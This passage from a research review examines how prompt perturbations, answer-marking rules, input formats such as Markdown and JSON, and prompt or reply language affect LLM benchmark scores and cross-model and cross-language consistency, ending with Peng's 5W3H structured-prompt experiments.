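Word-level damage hurt the commercial models about as much as the open-weight ones, while padding mainly hurt the open-weight ones. These are the worst cases, so a typical change does less harm. For example, random runs of spaces lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points, but spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.2. The losses also varied widely between tests. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's word-level drop runs from 4 to 17 points.

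GPT-5's losses from paraphrases and added text are unusual for such a capable model and may reflect the minimal reasoning setting the researchers used. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from American law school admission tests under three prompt conditions, including one with an expert persona, and its accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%. In Brittlebench, a persona lowered its score by 4 points. The comparison is imperfect because scores so close to 100% have little room to vary.

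A single change reordered the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This sounds dramatic, but two neighbours changing places is enough to count. Spearman's rank correlation shows how far the order moved:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the number of places model $k$ moved. If two neighbours out of six swap, $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which is not much worse than one swap. It was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, so padding reshuffled the models considerably more. The researchers did not include Claude or GPT-5 in this ranking.

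In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to three of the word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Reasoning can coincide with larger losses. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a keyboard error in one word out of ten on four tests. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with reasoning set to high, from about 91% accuracy on clean prompts in both cases. Part of the loss may come from missing information, because a wrong digit can change the correct answer to a maths problem, and damaged numbers dominated the maths failures in the study. Brittlebench does not put typos in equations or mathematical expressions, which might explain why typos lowered accuracy less there, but not why GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning set to high.

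Brittlebench tested each version of each question only once, so its measure of prompt sensitivity includes any random variation in a model's replies. The researchers therefore describe their figure as an upper bound. Repeating each version would separate random variation from prompt sensitivity, as *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) does.

### Sensitive models or rigid marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates with different instruction wording, option labels and ways of asking for an answer. The tests covered four small open-weight models and three commercial ones. They scored the replies with standard automatic methods, and again with an LLM judge that decided whether each reply meant the same as the gold answer.

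The contrast was greatest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under automatic marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the LLM judge, its average accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Hua and colleagues also give a range of 0.17 under the judge, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't be that far apart, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

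Rigid answer matching only partly explains this result. On multiple-choice questions, the automatic method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, as Sclar and colleagues did in their main results, while the LLM judge graded the model's written answer. The two methods therefore differ in what they measure as well as in how strictly they mark it. The judge's figure is more relevant to people who use a chatbot, because they see the written answer.

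Automatic marking can also work well if the rules are good enough. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions. Rankings were as stable with this program as with the judge, with an average correlation of 0.96 for both.

Rewording an LLM judge's instructions can change its verdicts, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that two-way judgements such as right or wrong are usually stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of replies to 50 questions from each test, under all 12 templates, and the human marks closely matched the judge's.

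By these human marks, individual answers are less stable than the averages suggest. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions had the same result under every template. On GPQA only 52% did, so Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on nearly half the questions. Changes that cancel out in the average don't affect Hua and colleagues' standard deviation, but they do count towards Brittlebench's prompt sensitivity.

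The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both find that ordinary rewording has little effect on average accuracy, with GPT-5 as the main exception. In Brittlebench, paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and the six open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2. Most of the larger drops came from typos, missing words, stray spaces and padding, none of which Hua and colleagues tested.

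Some of Brittlebench's losses may still come from how answers are scored. On the multiple-choice tests, its program counts an answer only if the model puts it inside a particular tag. Claude got 92.0% of clean questions right even without reasoning in the analysis of step-by-step reasoning, which excluded replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. Its average in the main results was 78.6%. Part of the gap could come from answers the program couldn't extract, and part from the two figures weighting the six tests differently.

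The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are also suspicious. Llama 3.3 70B got only 54% of them right before any changes, while Zhu and colleagues measured 70% for a Llama model about one ninth the size. Faulty marking is a plausible explanation, although the studies used different prompts.

Strict marking can be appropriate, however. On a programming test in Brittlebench, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 48% to 2%. Models copied errors from the prompt into their code, such as writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the code wouldn't run even if the logic was correct.

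In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured the choice of answer separately from its format. They asked eight small open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON, a format that stores information in labelled fields. They ran the original prompt and three paraphrases three times each. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, a program could extract valid JSON from 95% of replies to the original prompt but only 15% of replies to one paraphrase. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the figure fell from 99% to 31%. Both models still usually chose the same category as before, often more than 90% of the time. Other models, such as Mistral 7B, produced valid JSON at almost the same rate whatever the wording.

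A benchmark that scores only the JSON would show this as a collapse in accuracy, while one that accepts the category anywhere in the reply would show almost no change. The right choice depends on the use, because a person reading the reply would hardly notice the problem, but software that expects JSON would fail. Maiti and Chowdhury also limited replies to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut off some JSON after a long introduction.

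### Prose, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Most of the changes described so far are small variations on one layout, but other experiments give models the same information in different standard formats. Markdown marks headings and lists with symbols, while JSON and YAML use labelled fields. JSON encloses them in braces and quotation marks, and YAML mostly uses line breaks and indentation.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026), eleven models wrote database queries. They looked up what they needed in files that described the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a more compact format. A program then compared the results of their queries with reference results. The table shows the average accuracy, the standard deviation across the models (calculated from McMillan's rounded figures) and the accuracy of three individual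 models.

| Format | Average | Standard deviation across models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 75.4% | 12.7 points | 92% | 84% | 58% |
| Markdown | 74.9% | 10.2 points | 86% | 83% | 71% |
| JSON | 72.3% | 14.6 points | 88% | 85% | 51% |
| TOON | 72.3% | 11.7 points | 90% | 83% | 63% |

The differences between the formats' average scores were not statistically significant. But the spread across models was over 40% larger with JSON than with Markdown, even though the two averages were less than 3 points apart. More than half of the difference in spread comes from two Llama 4 models, which did much better with Markdown. So changing the format can change how much models' scores differ without changing the average much.

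McMillan tested each combination only once, so some of these differences may be chance. McMillan also reports that accuracy varied between formats by 1.6–5.4 points for commercial models and by 9.8–20.1 points for open-weight ones. The commercial range leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model whose accuracy varied by 12.2 points, so the pattern may have as much to do with a model's capability as with whether its weights are open.

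The information in a prompt can matter much more than its format. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), ten models checked whether reviews of medical research met a reporting standard. Their average accuracy was 45.2% without the standard's checklist and between 78.7% and 79.7% with it, whether the checklist was in Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text. These averages could hide opposite effects in different models.

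The same formatting change can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) had models calculate conditions in a small electricity grid. One change in the prompt format raised the average error of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.257 to 0.445 and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.772 to 0.672. The gap between the models more than halved, mostly because Gemini, the more accurate of the two, got worse.

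JSON had a similar effect in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026). When definitions in the prompt changed from prose to a block of JSON, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 91.3% to 78.8%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 52.5% to 55.8%. The gap between them shrank from 39 points to 23. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 100% in both formats, a ceiling that would hide any remaining difference. The paper calls the choice between prose and JSON a minor, model-specific effect, but GPT-5.4's 12.5-point loss without reasoning is substantial. Raw JSON also did badly in Peng's experiments with 5W3H prompts.

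### Models released in 2026

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models in July, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as using or avoiding particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and a program checked whether the essay followed them.

For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of rules followed never differed by more than 1.2 points between Markdown and plain text. Gemini's results were similarly close in some conditions, but with 40 rules its share was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text, while the other four models changed by less than 1 point. Eliav read the affected replies and found that many contained a fragment of Gemini's internal checking instead of the essay. Averaging the five models would have made this look like a small disadvantage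 of prose for all of them.

Eliav also gave the models an invented reference book in the four formats and asked for facts from it. Up to about 64,000 tokens, they answered almost every question correctly in every format. Larger differences appeared as the book approached the most text that a model could handle:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
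| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |

Plain text was the worst format for Haiku and the best for Sonnet. Markdown takes about 26% more tokens than plain text to convey the same facts. This difference in length might explain why Sonnet did better with plain text, but it doesn't explain why Haiku did worse or why Sonnet did well with tables, the longest format. Each percentage score is based on only 20 questions, which Eliav asked three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

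A conventional prompt can also put a recent model at a large disadvantage. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used the standard prompts from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks. These prompts include worked examples. On five tasks, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 87%. In one task where about half the correct answers were yes, GPT-5.4 answered yes 98.7% of the time. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered yes 45.5% of the time and its accuracy recovered. Format may not explain the whole difference, because removing the examples also changes the prompt's content. But testing with only the standard prompt would have made GPT-5.4 look much worse at the task than it was.

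Rewording alone usually has a smaller effect on these models. *SemVerBench* (2026) asked six models whether one version of a piece of software was compatible with another's requirements. Across three phrasings of the question, accuracy changed by at most 4.2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only 3.8 points apart, so phrasing could matter in a close comparison.

### What English prompts leave open

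Nearly all these experiments used English prompts, so they can't show whether a format makes results more alike across languages. Testing that would require results for each format in at least two languages.

The effects may not carry over, since a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. Labels can cause problems because templates and JSON fields often have English names, so a German request in such a template mixes two languages. Some changes are also impossible in certain languages. For instance, Chinese is written without spaces between words, so there is no space to remove.

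Typos may also affect results more in some languages than in others. Zhu and colleagues found that a misspelling breaks a word into unusual tokens, and that this fragmentation predicted which answers would change from right to wrong better than prompt length did. Languages differ in how their words divide into tokens, so the same number of typos may cause more fragmentation in one language than in another.

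In Zhu and colleagues' one test outside English, keyboard errors lowered accuracy on Chinese maths problems by 30 points. On English maths problems, the same kind of error lowered the accuracy of their four main open-weight models by between 7.5 and 18 points. The Chinese and English problems were different, so the larger drop might come from the problems rather than the language. A fair comparison would use translations of the same problems and introduce errors that human readers in each language find equally easy to correct.

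## Experiments that vary prompt and language together

Few experiments try several versions of a prompt in several languages. One of the largest concerns system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request.

### A thousand system prompts in five languages

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, built 1,000 system prompts, each by randomly combining up to 30 short instructions from a pool of 10,000. The pool covered ten categories, such as roles ("You are a mathematician") and appeals to emotion ("This is important to my career"). They tested the prompts on three small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 12B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MATH500 (mathematics problems) and UniMoral (moral judgements), in English, Chinese,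 Spanish, French and Hindi.

Let $a_{q,l}$ be the model's answer to question $q$ in language $l$, and $y_q$ the gold answer. Zhang and colleagues measured hard consistency and three other things for each prompt:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{mean}}=\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_l\left[\mathbf{1}(a_{q,l}=y_q)\right]$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{var}}=\operatorname{Var}_l\left(\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}(a_{q,l}=y_q)\right]\right)$$

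$$\text{Len}_{\text{var}}=\operatorname{Var}_l\left(\mathbb{E}_q\left[\text{Len}(a_{q,l})\right]\right)$$

These are average accuracy and the variance across languages in both accuracy and reply length. The cross-language spread is the square root of the accuracy variance.

The length measure is hard to interpret because it counts tokens, and languages differ in how many tokens a word takes. In the English and Norwegian experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Norwegian replies to Norwegian prompts had about 20% fewer words than English replies to English prompts, but 31% more tokens.

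Zhang and colleagues then used regression to estimate how each category of instruction affected the results. In this table, a positive number is an improvement.

| Category | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.026 | +0.029 | +0.030 |
| Emotion | +0.021 | +0.032 | +0.022 |
| Scenario ("The fate of the world depends on your answer") | +0.012 | +0.020 | +0.030 |
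| Behaviour ("Before you respond, rephrase the question") | −0.021 | −0.027 | +0.017 |
| Role | −0.015 | −0.030 | −0.058 |
| Style | −0.047 | −0.049 | −0.036 |
| Which language to use | −0.122 | −0.168 | −0.075 |

The published version labels the last column as variance, but the researchers probably flipped the measure before running the regression, so that higher values mean less variance. They flipped it when combining the four measures into one score, and the text says that reasoning, emotion and scenario instructions reduced the variance, which matches the column if it was flipped. If so, behavioural instructions made models less accurate but slightly more consistent across languages, although Zhang and colleagues list them among the harmful categories. If the label is literally correct, role and style instructions made results more alike across languages instead.

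The effects are small. The coefficients appear to be on a scale from 0 (the lowest value observed) to 1 (the highest), so step-by-step instructions improved stability by about 3% of the observed range. None of the instructions contained information about the question, so extra detail about the task can't explain the differences.

### Searching for a better prompt

Zhang and colleagues also used a program to search for better system prompts. They trained a small model to predict a prompt's results from its text. Over 25 rounds, the program altered prompts and kept those with the best predicted scores. Accuracy made up half the score, accuracy variance a quarter, and consistency and length variance an eighth each.

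They report gains of 5–10% on all four measures, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table compares the average random prompt with the average optimised one. The spread is the standard deviation across languages, calculated from the published variances.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, optimised | Spread, random | Spread, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen | 39.9% | 49.7% | 12.2 points | 13.4 points |
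| MMLU-Pro | Llama | 31.9% | 37.3% | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma | 50.1% | 65.6% | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| MATH500 | Qwen | 58.5% | 68.6% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| MATH500 | Llama | 24.9% | 28.5% | 12.2 | 16.1 |
| MATH500 | Gemma | 67.0% | 79.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| UniMoral | Qwen | 57.7% | 67.9% | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| UniMoral | Llama | 55.9% | 58.9% | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| UniMoral | Gemma | 66.9% | 64.0% | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The system prompt changed the spread between languages, but the direction depended on the task. The spread fell by at least 40% for every model on moral judgements but rose for every model on MMLU-Pro, even though accuracy on that test improved. Averaging the three tests hides this difference, because the large drop on moral judgements outweighs most of the increases elsewhere.

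The random prompts are also a weak baseline. Many contained distracting instructions, such as to answer like Shakespeare, and some told the model to switch languages. The optimised prompts were usually shorter and had fewer distracting instructions. The share of reasoning steps in the question's language rose from 41% with random prompts to 71% with optimised prompts for Hindi, and from 50% to 95% for Spanish. A developer who already uses a plain system prompt would probably gain less from optimising it.

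The same prompts probably would not suit much larger models. Zhang and colleagues ranked prompts by how well they worked with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The rankings for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter models was only 0.25.

### Rewriting a single instruction

In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) changed the wording of one instruction without changing its content. Mason had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translate the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into Chinese, French and Spanish, then gave four models the prompt in each language. The user messages were always in English.

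One instruction told the model not to use certain tools while saving changes to a project. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it every time in English but never in Chinese. After Mason rewrote the instruction as a list of what was disabled and what was required, Haiku followed it every time in Chinese too. Averaged over the four models, the variance across languages fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029.

This experiment is close to an ideal test of whether rewriting a request can narrow the gap between languages, but the evidence is weak. Mason compared the rewritten instruction's 0.128 fall in variance with the changes in variance for 21 instructions that were not rewritten, and it was the largest of the 22. The p-value of 0.045 is 1/22, the lowest this test can give. The comparison also favours the rewritten instruction, because at least 11 of the others started with a variance of 0.113 or less and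 so could not have fallen by as much. Each result comes from only three trials, and the paper gives Gemini's original score in Chinese for the rewritten instruction as 1 in one place and 0 in another.

Mason argues that commands carry different social force in different languages, while statements of fact do not. A simpler explanation is that the original instruction, with its chain of conditions, was garbled in translation. No native speaker checked the translations. Mason's grouping of the 22 instructions also counts against the social explanation, because the direct group includes plain commands such as "Don't do X", yet conditional instructions varied 2.9 times as much across languages as direct ones.

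### Which part of the prompt is in which language

A prompt can contain more than one language, for example with English instructions followed by a question in Hindi. Some experiments change the language of only one part of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compared English system prompts with ones translated into the language of the question. Translation raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 51.0% and cut the spread across languages from 10.4 to 10.0 points. They acknowledge that the change in variance, though statistically significant, is too small to matter much in practice.

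In other studies, English prompts often gave better results. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, models usually did better on maths and exam questions when the prompt was in English and told them to reason in English. The advantage over a fully translated prompt was largest in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results changed least. In *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of instruction following, English instructions improved the performance of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo in medium- and low-resource languages, but not in high-resource ones.

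These results conflict less than they seem to. Four of the five languages in Zhang and colleagues' experiment have plenty of training text, so English instructions had less room to help. Zhang and colleagues also changed only the language of the system prompt, whereas *DeepSEA* changed the language of the model's reasoning as well. English may have helped there by improving the models' reasoning rather than their understanding of the instructions.

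Researchers have also tried translating only part of a prompt. *Beyond English* (2025) separates the instruction, the context, the worked examples and the output, each of which can be in English or the original language. The best choice depends on the task. According to the review in *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), one study found that translating only the context into English helped with summaries and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. In another study, translating only the worked examples gave the best results in low-resource languages but made little difference in high-resource ones.

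But worked examples in other languages sometimes work better than English ones. In *Blessing of Multilinguality*, Tu, Xue and Shi (2025) kept the instructions in English and changed only the language of six examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy on maths problems in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai was 44.2% with English examples, 51.0% with examples in a mixture of high-resource languages and 54.9% with examples in the language of the problem. Across eight models and three tests, mixed-language examples beat English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. Adding irrelevant sentences in another language to English examples also helped somewhat, so the benefit doesn't come only from the examples being in a more familiar language.

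*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects most clearly. The researchers independently varied the language of the instructions, the source text and the reply between English, Spanish and Chinese, for 27 combinations. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An output succeeded only if it had the right meaning, used the right language and followed the formatting rules. The table shows the average success rate for each language used in the instructions, source text and reply.

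| Part | English | Spanish | Chinese | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 74.4% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 1.8 points |
| Source text | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 2.9 |
| Reply | 81.9% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 11.3 |

The language of the reply mattered about six times as much as the language of the instructions. Some of this comes from strict marking, under which, for example, a Chinese reply failed if it kept the English word in "Room 327". On a subset of the outputs, a more lenient rule raised the success rate for Spanish replies from 55.0% to 63.7% but barely changed the rate for Chinese. The range of success rates was also much smaller, at 5.2 points, on tasks where the model had to extract a final value such as a time or a name, because many of those answers look the same in every language.

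The benefit of translating a prompt may therefore depend largely on whether the translation also changes the language the model writes in. Zhan and colleagues used the same prompt template throughout, so their results don't show whether a different format would have narrowed the 11-point range.

### "Answer in Norwegian"

In their experiment with 68 questions, Nguyen and colleagues added a cue to the prompt only when they wanted a reply in the other language. The cue was "answer in Norwegian:" or, in Norwegian, "svar på engelsk:" (answer in English).

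Some algebra shows how much the cue could explain. Let $p=1$ for a Norwegian prompt, $r=1$ for a Norwegian reply, and $k=1$ if the prompt has the added cue. Each variable is otherwise 0. Suppose the average length of a reply in words is

$$y=\mu+\alpha p+\beta r+\gamma pr+\kappa k$$

where $\gamma$ is the true interaction between the two languages and $\kappa$ is the effect of the cue. The cue appears exactly when the languages differ, so $k=p+r-2pr$. Substituting this gives

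$$y=\mu+(\alpha+\kappa)p+(\beta+\kappa)r+(\gamma-2\kappa)pr$$

The experiment can estimate only the three combinations in brackets. From the average lengths, these are about −160, −224 and +300 words. Two very different explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Effect of cue | Effect of Norwegian prompt | Effect of Norwegian reply | True interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue has no effect | 0 | −160 words | −224 words | +300 words |
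| There is no interaction | −150 words | −9 words | −74 words | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts within a single reply language, but only one prompt in each pair has the cue. If the cue makes replies 150 words shorter, perhaps because the model treats the request as a translation task, the language of the prompt hardly matters. They describe these comparisons as free of confounds but acknowledge the problem in an appendix.

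They also capped replies, usually at 1,000 tokens. Of the 110 replies that appeared to stop mid-sentence, 58 were Norwegian replies to Norwegian prompts. Without the cap, those replies would have been longer and the apparent interaction even larger.

Adding the cue to all four kinds of prompt would remove the main confound, but the researchers would still have to choose the cue's language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared English cues such as "Respond in German" with cues in the target language, such as "Antworte auf Deutsch". Using Llama 3.1 8B, it scored replies in 32 languages on whether they used the requested language and stayed relevant to the question.

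English cues and target-language cues had average scores within 2 points of each other, but their scores for individual languages often differed widely. When the target was Japanese, a Japanese cue scored 72.6 and an English cue 48.0. When it was Danish, the English cue scored 80.6 and the Danish cue 47.7. Each type did better in 15 languages, and two languages tied. The language of the cue strongly affected which languages did well but hardly changed the overall spread. Excluding English as a target, the standard deviation across languages was about 13 points with English cues and 12 with target-language cues.

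### Tool calls and structured output

A rigid output format can turn a harmless difference between languages into a failure. To use a booking system, for example, a model writes a tool call, often in JSON, that names an operation and gives a value for each field. Suppose a Spanish speaker asks for a business-class seat and the software accepts only "economy" or "business". If the model fills in "ejecutiva", a Spanish reader would understand it, but the booking would fail.

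*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure in multilingual tool use, in which the model understands the request and picks the right tool but writes a value in the wrong language. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to training that concentrates on English, where the user's words and the values the software expects are usually in the same language.

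Standard checks can miss this failure. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) separately measures whether the output has the right JSON structure and whether the model's reasoning is in the user's language. A call containing "ejecutiva" could pass both checks, because the JSON is valid and the reasoning is in Spanish. Catching the error requires checking the value itself, which the dataset also does.

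In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, models followed the formatting rules 87–89% of the time across reply languages, but the share of replies fully in the right language fell from 96.5% for English to 86.0% for Chinese. These results also suggest that keeping to a format is not the main difficulty. However, the rules were simple, such as writing a single sentence, so compliance with JSON might vary more.

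Chauhan and colleagues greatly reduced the errors by training models on correct examples. More complex training methods added little. Using JSON therefore doesn't make the failure inevitable. Listing the permitted values in the tool's description might also help and would be easy to test.

The language of the tool descriptions can also affect how many tasks a model completes. In *SEATauBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini and a large Qwen3 model completed 68% of tasks on average when all the descriptions were in English and 55% when they were in five languages. Most of the drop came when the first non-English language was added. That language was always Thai, so the drop could be due to Thai itself, the mixture of languages or the loss of English descriptions.

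*From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) reports that even strong multilingual models get markedly worse at tool calling outside English. These studies show how a rigid format can widen the gap between languages, but they don't measure by how much, because they don't test the same requests in both that format and ordinary prose in each language.

### Evidence from stronger models

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the broadest experiment that crosses prompts with languages. It tested nine prompting strategies, such as step-by-step reasoning and assigning a role, on four open-weight LLM judges in 27 languages. A strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's, and the effects were less stable in low-resource languages. Averaging over all the languages hid this. The effect of a prompt therefore depended on both the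 model and the language, but this may not apply to models that write text rather than score it.

Experiments on commercial models usually change only the language. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on programming tasks involving local languages and conventions. Translating the instructions into English, while keeping the data and automatic checks the same, changed the success rate by at most 7 points, and by less than 5 in six of the nine combinations of model and language. The tasks were difficult mainly because they required handling text and rules specific to each language.

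In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models also had similar accuracy in Persian and English, but they answered up to a fifth of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. The study asked each question only once in each language, so some of these differences may be random.

In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2, a strong commercial model, translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese. They used four types of prompt, each written in Chinese, Spanish and English. Two professional translators scored the translations out of 10.

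| Prompt | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Task only | 7.84 |
| With an expert role | 8.35 |
| With background on the article | 8.30 |
| With role, background, audience and purpose | 8.66 |

The language of the prompt made almost no difference to the scores, which averaged 8.20 for Chinese and 8.33 for both Spanish and English. The full prompt's advantage of 0.82 points came mostly from a drop in major style errors, each of which lowered the score by half a point, from 2.0 to 0.5 per translation. Since this prompt also contained the most information, the gain can't be credited to its layout.

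The published averages also don't show whether the effect of prompt type depends on language, because Lai and Li report them separately for each prompt type and each language, but not for the 12 combinations. The individual marks could be used to estimate this for GPT-5.2, but only roughly, because there are only four articles per combination. Among the studies of leading commercial models discussed here, only Peng's experiments with 5W3H prompts in three languages report results for each combination of prompt design and language.

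## Experiments with structured statements of intent

Peng, a professor of computer science at Huizhou University in China, released three experiments on the 5W3H layout in March 2026. The layout has separate fields for what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much and how it should feel. These experiments come closest to testing whether a fuller statement of intent makes outputs more alike across languages and models.

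| Experiment | Languages | Models | Kinds of prompt | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max, Kimi | 3 | 540 |
| Three-language | Chinese, English, Japanese | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max, Kimi | 4 | 2,160 |
| Six-prompt | Chinese, English, Japanese | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3,240 |

Each experiment had 60 tasks, split equally among business analysis, technical writing and travel guides. DeepSeek-V3 scored every output for goal alignment (GA), from 1 to 5. The three-language experiment reused the 540 Chinese outputs, so its Chinese results don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

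### One task in three forms

One business task concerned China's market for new energy vehicles, mostly electric and hybrid cars. The one-line prompt was "Analyze the competitive landscape of China's new energy vehicle market". Shortened and translated, the raw JSON version looks like this:

```json
{
  "what": {"task": "analyse competition between makers of new energy vehicles in China"},
  "why": {"purpose": "support a strategic decision"},
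  "who": {"audience": "senior managers", "role": "industry analyst"},
  "how_to_do": {"methods": ["Porter's five forces", "market shares"]},
  "how_much": {"word_count": 2000},
  "how_feel": {"tone": "professional"}
}
```

In the three-language experiment, Peng put the fields under headings. Arranged that way, the same task would read roughly as follows:

```
Task Goal (What): Analyse competition between makers of new energy vehicles.
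Purpose (Why): Help executives make strategic decisions.
Role & Audience (Who): A senior analyst writing for car-industry executives.
Timing (When): Use 2024 data.
Context (Where): Cover China only.
Method (How to do): Apply Porter's five forces and compare the top five brands.
Quantitative Requirements (How much): About 2,000 words, with tables.
Expected Style (How feel): Professional and objective, no investment advice.
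```

The Chinese experiment used ordinary prose with the same content and no headings. Both prose versions contain far more information than the one-line prompt, and more than the JSON, which doesn't limit the data to 2024 or ask for tables. Peng acknowledges that the JSON and prose versions may not match.

### Gains and losses in Chinese

The effect of the 5W3H prose depended on the task. The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

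$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{5W3H}}-\bar{x}_{\text{one-line}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

| Tasks | One-line | Raw JSON | 5W3H prose | d, 5W3H against one-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.82 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 0.895 |
| Technical | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.78 | 0.600 |
| Travel | 4.80 | 3.95 | 4.53 | −0.547 |
| All | 4.34 | 4.09 | 4.61 | 0.374 |

The effect size for travel looks large partly because travel scores varied little. Travel guides lost 0.27 points, while business reports gained 0.68.

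Peng attributes the reversal to ambiguity. A request to analyse a market could be answered with a few sentences or a 10,000-word investment report, so it helps to name the readers and the purpose. But most people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want much the same thing, and extra requirements give the model more to get wrong.

Some 5W3H prompts added details that no model could have guessed. For a task about psychological training for firefighters, the 5W3H prompt specified a team of 25, three sessions a week and a budget of ¥80,000. Its output scored 5, while the one-line prompt produced a generic template that scored 3.

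The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models fell from 0.98 points with one-line prompts to 0.67 with 5W3H. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest both times, but it was also the judge, and Peng suspects it favoured its own outputs. Between the other two models, Qwen-Max and Kimi, the gap fell only from 0.20 to 0.15.

### English and Japanese

The three-language experiment added AI-expanded prompts. To make one, the user enters one sentence at lateni.com, an online tool that Peng created, and a language model fills in the other seven fields. The resulting prompt is about 1,000 words long and has the same labelled layout as the hand-written ones. Here are the average GA scores and their standard deviation across the three languages, calculated from averages over the models.

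| Prompt | Chinese | English | Japanese | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.64 | 0.15 |
| Raw JSON | 4.09 | 2.45 | 3.39 | 0.83 |
| Hand-written 5W3H | 4.61 | 4.23 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| AI-expanded 5W3H | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.39 | 0.13 |

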